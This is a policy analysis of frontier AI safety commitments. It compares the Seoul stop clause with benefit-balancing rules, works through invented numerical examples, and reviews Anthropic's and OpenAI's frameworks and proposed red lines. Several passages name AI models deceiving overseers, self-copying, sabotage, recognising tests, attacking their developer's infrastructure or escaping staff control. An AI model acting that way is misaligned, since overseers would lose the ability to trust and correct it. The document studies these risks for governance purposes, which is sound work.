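# Absolute Risk Limits and Benefit Balancing in Frontier AI Commitments

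## What the Seoul commitments promise and what balancing would change

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the risks of the most advanced AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted. "Frontier AI" means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so the promises cover different models as the technology improves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of the severe risks involved, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Each signatory promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the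 risk below that level.

A developer could instead weigh the good a model is likely to do against the harm it might cause, and proceed if the good is greater, even where the possible harm is a catastrophe. Some developers' safety frameworks now call for this kind of judgement. Balancing can allow a developer to proceed when the risk is over the limit, which the Seoul approach rules out however large the benefit.

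### Who signed

The UK Government's press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before a follow-up summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty. The news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The Chinese company DeepSeek is on neither list.

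The original signatories' first obligation was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Many missed the deadline, and eight of the twenty had still not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The research non-profit METR, which indexes these documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that have published no framework and two doubtful cases: IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

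On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union made a parallel promise in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They singled out models that could help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

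The ministers promised to identify thresholds but attached no duty to halt anything above them. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that companies would establish the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to determine where risks become severe. A shared scale would have given companies a common reference for their separate limits, but two years later none was in use. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that company thresholds differed substantially in scope and precision. The researchers were still working on a method for deriving a common minimum.

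### Paragraphs II, III and IV

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, and paragraphs II to IV contain the limit. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, reproduces all eight in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In paragraph II the companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will check whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They will also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A closing note lets a company define its thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations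 for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes that condition usable by counting a threshold as specific enough when several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on the same model.

Paragraph III concerns mitigations, the measures that keep risk within the thresholds. Its two examples are modifying how the system behaves and securing the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Because a stolen model can do damage even if it was never released, the companies' promise covers development as well as release.

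Under Paragraph IV, the companies will continue to develop and deploy "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. A model that could in principle help someone build a weapon therefore breaches the limit only if the remaining risk exceeds the threshold after the developer has trained it to refuse, restricted who may use it and secured its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes company frameworks that follow the same order, testing capabilities before mitigation and analysing residual risk afterwards. Paragraph IV also contains a stop clause. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds.

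The rest of the document softens this strong language a good deal. The commitments are voluntary and name no regulator or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt but added in the UK Government's release that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The law firm Freshfields reads the text as leaving each company to decide for itself which risks are intolerable. Companies are to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody else has to approve the result. Raman and colleagues point out that no common definition or scale of intolerable risk exists, so there is no outside standard to measure a company's threshold against. Their own definition includes large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, while the company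 frameworks they reviewed focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. A company could set its threshold so high that no model it is likely to build would reach it, and still comply with the wording of the commitments. The company also judges whether residual risk has stayed below its threshold.

"In the extreme" is ambiguous. It may only describe the case that follows, in which every mitigation has failed, so that the stop clause applies whenever that case arises. Or it may limit the clause to some rarer class of emergency. The first reading fits the paragraph better, because the sentence before the stop clause already allows work to continue only below the thresholds. Still, a company that wanted more latitude could use the second reading. The preamble gives it even more, because the signatories note there that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promise to give public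 reasons when they do. A developer that raises its threshold and publishes its reasons has arguably stayed within the text.

Still, the document contains no exception for benefits. The drafters had benefits in mind, since the signatories also undertake to build frontier AI that helps to address the world's greatest challenges. The drafters also wrote a balancing test into paragraph VII, where a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Paragraph IV has no such test. The document also has no competitor clause, which would let a developer change its safeguards or its duty to stop according to what rivals do, and no instruction to count only marginal risk, which is the risk a company's model adds to what other developers' models already impose.

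### Risk, thresholds and expected loss

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination. Their example from American aviation is a rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the Seoul commitments, an intolerable-risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which the developer says it will not develop or deploy.

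AI developers cannot yet measure risk nearly as confidently as the aviation industry can. There have been few past incidents, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. Companies therefore rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards. These thresholds serve as a stand-in for risk because ability is easier to test than risk is to estimate. But the danger from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A model can exceed a capability threshold and still remain below the intolerable-risk threshold, provided the safeguards work.

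Koessler and colleagues recommend connecting the two kinds of threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses that to work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too great without further safeguards. They think the resulting estimates should inform the decision but not settle it, at least until the estimates improve.

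Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20,000 units is an expected loss of 20. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. In an invented example, 200 attempts a year with a 1% success rate and $50 million of damage per success give an expected loss of $100 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected loss becomes $150 million, of which the model accounts for $50 million.

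Their formula also has a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and less than 1 if only vetted users get access. Publishing the weights can raise it above 1, because anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. The same model therefore carries different risks under different release plans, and a developer usually has more than two to choose from.

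### Four decision rules

The available options always include holding the model back. Each option *x* has a probability *p(x)* of causing a catastrophe and an expected benefit *B(x)*. A catastrophe causes a loss of *C*, measured in the same units as the benefit. The option's expected loss is then *p(x)* × *C*, and its net value is *B(x)* − *p(x)* × *C*.

- Strict lexical priority: choose the option with the lowest *p(x)*. Benefits count only for breaking a tie between options whose risk is exactly equal.
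- Ceiling rule: fix a level *c* and forbid every option with *p(x)* above *c*. The rule contains nothing about benefits for the options that remain.
- Balancing rule: permit an option if *B(x)* is greater than *p(x)* × *C*, however high *p(x)* may be.
- Ceiling with balancing: permit an option only if *p(x)* is no higher than *c* and *B(x)* is also greater than *p(x)* × *C*.

Lexical priority picks a single option, or several that tie on both counts. The other three rules only sort options into permitted and forbidden, so we also need to assume how a developer chooses among the permitted ones. Suppose a developer under the plain ceiling takes the permitted option with the largest benefit, as a business probably would, and a developer under either balancing rule takes the permitted option with the highest net value. If no other option is permitted, the developer holds back.

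The Seoul text is a ceiling rule. Companies may proceed while residual risk stays below the threshold, which means that they may accept some risk, and a company with two acceptable release plans has no duty under paragraph IV to pick the safer one. Under lexical priority it would have to pick the safer one every time, however slight the difference and whatever the cost in benefits. (A risk exactly at the threshold already counts as a breach in the Seoul text, a detail that changes nothing in what follows.)

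Anyone who puts avoiding catastrophe before every other goal has a reason to want a ceiling, though strictly that view calls for more than a ceiling. Koessler and colleagues argue more practically that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk was acceptable, and that a limit fixed beforehand makes this harder. They also see a place for benefits at an earlier stage, because whoever sets the threshold can set it higher for a technology that promises more. Paragraph II does not rule this out, so a Seoul threshold may already reflect benefits. The stop clause only prevents the company from weighing them again when a particular model exceeds the threshold.

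Read literally, the clause makes each threshold a red line, a limit that no amount of benefit may override. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, also used the term "red line" when she welcomed the commitments, but she meant the point at which development becomes unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation, and she did not mention benefits.

Google, one of the signatories, had already adopted a form of balancing in its 2018 AI principles. In a passage quoted by Koessler and colleagues, Google said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". The word "substantially" makes this stricter than the balancing rule above, but it still sets no level of risk that large enough benefits could not justify.

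### One choice under four rules

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can hold it back, release it only to vetted users, or release it generally. The ceiling is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Benefits and the harm from a catastrophe are measured in the same unit, which can stand for any fixed amount of social value. The figures are invented.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Net value if a catastrophe costs 20,000 | Net value if a catastrophe costs 50,000 |
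|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 0.05% | 20 | 10 | −5 |
| General release | 0.3% | 100 | 40 | −50 |

In the first case, a catastrophe causes a loss of 20,000 units. Restricted release has an expected loss of 0.0005 × 20,000, or 10, and a net value of 10. General release has an expected loss of 60 and a net value of 40. A developer following lexical priority holds back, because that is the only option with zero risk. The plain ceiling rules out general release, which carries three times the permitted risk, so a developer following it chooses restricted release. Adding the balancing test doesn't change that choice, because restricted release has a positive net value. A developer who only balances chooses general release, accepting a 0.3% chance of catastrophe for 100 units of benefit.

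If the Seoul signatories replaced their stop clause with a balancing rule, they could release to the public a model that they must now keep off the market. People usually have this case in mind when they describe the ceiling as cautious and balancing as permissive.

If the catastrophe instead causes a loss of 50,000 units and everything else stays the same, the expected loss from restricted release rises to 25, more than its benefit of 20, and general release does far worse. The developer who uses balancing therefore does not release, and neither does the developer who combines a ceiling with balancing. The developer who uses only a ceiling still chooses restricted release, because the 0.05% chance of catastrophe is below the 0.1% limit and the rule does not require the benefit to exceed the expected loss. A ceiling is thus stricter than balancing about large risks that come with large benefits,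 but laxer about small risks whose benefits are too slight to justify them. The combined rule is always at least as strict as either, because it permits only what both permit.

The ceiling in the example limits the probability of one specified catastrophe, so the result is the same even if the catastrophe is two and a half times as severe. If risk includes severity, a ceiling should arguably account for this difference. A developer could do so by limiting expected loss instead, to 20 units for example. Restricted release would then pass if the catastrophe meant a loss of 20,000 units and fail if it meant a loss of 50,000. This ceiling would still ignore benefits. It would forbid a release with an expected loss of 25 and a benefit of 1,000, but permit one with an expected loss of 15 and a benefit of 2.

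The rules also differ in how much a developer has to know. To apply the plain ceiling in the example, the developer needs to know only whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 0.1%. Even that is hard to determine, and the answer can depend on how the developer treats uncertainty. Raman and colleagues distinguish two tests for uplift, the help a model gives to someone attempting harm. The developer can compare the threshold with its average estimate or with the upper end of the plausible range. Suppose the average estimate for restricted release is 0.05% but the range runs up to 0.2%. The release would pass the first test but fail the second.

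To balance, the developer needs to estimate the probabilities themselves, the benefits and the harm of a catastrophe, all on one scale. It prefers general release if the harm of a catastrophe is below 32,000 units, restricted release between 32,000 and 40,000, and no release from 40,000 upwards. Increasing that single estimate by about a quarter can therefore change the decision from general release to no release. Real estimates are much less precise. For the annual damage from cybercrime without AI, a harm that occurs every day and leaves records, Anterola and colleagues rely on a figure of about 500 billion dollars, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to a trillion. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any figure.

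## What developers' own frameworks say about stopping and about benefits

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Seoul commitments, and each has its own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Anthropic considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and commits to delay only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI considers whether safeguards have made the risk low enough, and does not count benefits in that test.

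Anthropic's rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI has two documents. The main one is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting that framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI published the other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union.

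### Anthropic's thresholds and its duty to delay

Anthropic's policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, by which the company means the most severe harms AI could cause, such as existential threats. In the introduction Anthropic describes one of its aims, from the point of view of the world at large, as making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". It then sets four capability thresholds:

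- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons of this kind. Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.
- An AI system has enough access, independence and capacity for deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
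- AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the industry recommendations are more demanding. At the second threshold, for instance, it says a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if they are well funded and try to steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats and to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse. Those protections include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may bypass the filters, and security controls.

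Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standards unilaterally and unconditionally. Its firmest promises are therefore about safeguards, and they do not limit how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. Anthropic could keep all of these promises while the remaining risk rose, because a more capable model can do more damage when a safeguard fails.

The duty to stop, which is in an appendix on competitors, applies in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the fourth threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every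 competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

In any other situation, Anthropic may stop but does not have to. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In its April revision of the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Under the Seoul text, by contrast, a company must stop whenever it cannot keep residual risk below its threshold, whatever its competitors do.

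Both duties depend on the fourth threshold, which Anthropic for now assesses only for AI research. The company would count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also count it as crossed if AI progress accelerated dramatically. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect at least twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase and will speed up progress further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency together would ordinarily give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold improvement, because two ninefold gains would fit into one year.

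In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had met the test of accelerating progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. So it is unclear whether the company has a "highly capable" model in the policy's sense. An expected model could be enough to trigger the first duty to delay, because that duty covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But the duty would apply only if the company also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

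A model can cross this threshold without being highly dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### How Anthropic weighs risks against benefits

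Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has released to the public, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. (A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The analysis has four parts:

1. For each threat, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also discusses whether it has crossed the relevant capability threshold and, where this applies, whether it meets the standard it recommends for the industry.
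2. It assesses the overall risk.
3. It makes a "risk-benefit determination", in which it explains whether it believes that the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.
4. It explains how it will monitor and reduce the risks from then on.

In the first part, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the first part. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned anyway. If the misalignment were pervasive, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent or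 limit a catastrophe. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow.

These claims express likelihoods in words such as "somewhat likely", but the exact form of the balancing rule requires a numerical probability. A determination based on them therefore has to be a matter of judgement.

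Anthropic gives itself almost complete freedom over the third part. The policy does not list which benefits count or set a margin by which they must exceed the risks. It also sets no level of overall risk that would rule a model out, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify a risk that Anthropic itself considers high. Anthropic does not say what it will do if it finds that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Given the aim in the introduction, it would presumably not go ahead, but it has promised only to explain its view.

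Anthropic's framework is more specific about benefits in one case. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must analyse the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier. These include its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Anthropic's place among the leading developers can thus count in favour of a risky model. Outsiders would find that benefit hard to value, and the company can hardly be neutral about it.

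Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and collect internal criticism of it, usually with some outside feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide what to develop and deploy, so these two people usually decide whether the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

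Anthropic must seek external review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. It must share every section of the full report with at least one reviewer, though different reviewers may see different sections, and it may withhold only what it must for legal reasons. The trustees can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their views on its reasoning and on any important claim they dispute. A disputed risk-benefit determination could therefore become public, though the reviewer cannot overturn it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not examine the substance of its decisions.

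ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR researchers saw internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. But the company "redacted a lot" before publication, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He promised a further report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

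### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

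| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of relevant security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
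| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. It also requires security controls during the model's development to prevent theft. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

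This is because a Critical model can be dangerous inside the company. OpenAI wants protection from outside attackers, malicious insiders and the model itself. A model that could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems might use that ability against OpenAI's own infrastructure. If AI research were fully automated, new abilities could appear faster than staff could identify the risks, and staff might lose control of the system.

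For all three capabilities, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified them when it wrote this in 2025, so a model reaching Critical then would have stopped development at once. But this requirement ends when OpenAI completes the specification, which it writes itself. The company may then continue if the safeguards it has in place sufficiently minimize the risk, so a model can reach Critical and still be within OpenAI's limit on risk.

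OpenAI has since applied the level in this way. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* designated the company's first Critical model and announced stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released a model with the same rating to a small group of vetted customers. The model, GPT-6 Cyber, finds and exploits security flaws. OpenAI pointed to the benefits for defenders. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Under the framework, though, such benefits cannot make up for inadequate safeguards.

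### What "sufficiently minimize" demands

OpenAI describes a procedure for assessing the risk that remains after safeguards, but gives no number for how much is acceptable. Staff first identify every plausible way a deployment could lead to severe harm. They match each one to safeguards, then decide how to measure whether those safeguards work and how well they must perform. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of residual risk and any limitations of the evidence.

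OpenAI can argue in three ways that its safeguards against misuse by people are sufficient. It can argue that the model is robust, meaning that users cannot get dangerous help from it even with tricks designed to defeat its refusals, that monitoring would catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that access is restricted to people OpenAI has reason to trust. One of these arguments can be enough if the safeguards address every plausible known route to severe harm. A model with weak refusals could therefore pass if only vetted users had access to it.

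A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers the model's capability, the threat, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group can recommend deployment or ask for more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, under conditions meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

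The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". That person may decide without the group. The board may reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

The requirement sets a limit, because a model with insufficient safeguards is not allowed to go ahead, but OpenAI decides case by case where that limit lies. This fits poorly with the Seoul requirement that thresholds be set in advance and be checkable. Two competent evaluators could agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough.

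OpenAI often mentions benefits, but as a reason for having safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it predicted that some of AI's most transformative benefits would come from the same capabilities it tracks as dangerous, and said that early work on safeguards would make those benefits available safely. The framework has no step for comparing benefits with residual risk, though nothing in it prevents an executive from considering benefits when deciding how much risk to accept. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but unlike Anthropic, it has no duty to explain why the benefits justify the risks.

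### OpenAI's framework for regulators

The Frontier Governance Framework has a plainer stop clause. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that sufficiently minimize it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development, internal use or release. The wording is close to that of the Seoul commitments, but the explicit prohibition covers deployment and does not mention development.

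To decide whether residual risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are proportionate, and it adds a safety margin. Benefits are not among the factors. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it, as a precaution. It must also document why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail.

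OpenAI uses figures in this document to define which harms count. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. These figures don't set a ceiling on risk, because a ceiling would also need a probability, and OpenAI gives none in its rule for accepting risk. The threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, so the document made for regulators applies to many more possible accidents. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

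### Which decision rule each text contains

| Framework | When the company must stop | Standard for safeguards | Role of benefits | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that risk is contained, or if its risk reduction falls short of uniformly safe competitors | Maintain or improve existing protections; a strong argument that risk is contained when it has a clear lead | Every Risk Report must explain whether they justify the risks | Balancing, with a ceiling in some competitive situations |
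| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No deployment at High, and no further development at Critical, without sufficient safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A motive for safeguards, but no part of the test | Ceiling, with no stated level |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No deployment if residual risk exceeds acceptable levels | Reduce risk to acceptable levels, with a safety margin | No part of the rule for accepting risk | Ceiling, with no stated level |

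Neither company follows lexical priority, since both may accept some risk of catastrophe when a safer option is available. Anthropic comes closest to combining a risk ceiling with benefit balancing when it has a clear lead. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it would still have to explain publicly why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it lost the lead, it might no longer need the argument about containment, but it would still have to justify the risk publicly.

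Like any limit based on risk alone, OpenAI's rule lets a model with trivial benefits go ahead as long as its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's rule would stop that model, provided the company judged the benefits honestly.

OpenAI's more recent statements add to what it requires before a release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before a model can advance to the next. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. At each stage, it assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so this is still a ceiling on risk, applied earlier and more often.

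OpenAI has gone further on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and has brought benefits into the decision. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and that whether to proceed must also depend on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Benefits therefore matter only once the safety condition is met, as under a ceiling with balancing. The post is not part of either framework, and OpenAI assigns the weighing of benefits to the public, whereas Anthropic assigns it to its own executives.

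## The case for limits that no benefit can override

OpenAI made a more sweeping promise on 30 November 2026. In a blog post that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman helped write, according to A News, the company said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Taken literally, the promise means that no benefit, not even a cure for cancer, would justify giving up that control.

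Scientists and campaigners had been asking for such limits since at least 2024. The case for them rests on four claims: nobody can undo the worst catastrophes, nobody knows how likely they are, most of the people exposed never agreed to the risk, and the developer that estimates the benefits also profits from them.

### Who wants absolute limits, and how absolute they are

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, a group that included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They proposed that no AI system should:

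- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

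Benefits play no part in any of these limits. However, the limit on copying and self-improvement is not absolute, because a human can approve an exception and is free to weigh the benefits when doing so. The others have no exceptions, though people could argue at length over what counts as "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". The limit on cyberattacks applies to what a system can do, so a developer could not meet it just by keeping the system away from criminals. If OpenAI was right to rate GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, that model has probably crossed this limit, even though only vetted customers can use it.

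The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a later meeting in Shanghai, where they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate verification. Their latest declaration, signed in London in 2026, is about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports practical priorities, such as protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening safeguards on frontier models.

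The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has support well beyond the scientific community. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state, 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which the organisers define as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The organisers think rival states could agree on at least these prohibitions, since every state wants to avoid a disaster that crosses borders.

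That definition is absolute, but the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line. It only gives examples, some stricter than others. Under these examples, no one may give an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. But a developer may, with explicit human authorisation, build a system that can replicate itself, and an army may use lethal autonomous weapons if humans keep meaningful control and clear accountability.

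The organisers report that the same six areas of danger came up independently at every workshop, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and children's safety. Participants found it harder to agree on specific limits. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, one of the two organisations that run the campaign, lists seven areas and states that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

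In their 2025 Berkeley recommendations on thresholds, Raman and colleagues write that "Intolerable risks are absolute" and argue that no benefit should deter reasonable efforts to avoid them. At lower levels of risk, however, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits. They also separate a red line from the threshold that protects it. For example, if self-replication is the red line, the threshold should come several levels earlier. A developer that crosses a threshold doesn't always have to stop, because stronger risk management is sometimes enough. The thresholds should be flexible enough to change as tests and safeguards improve.

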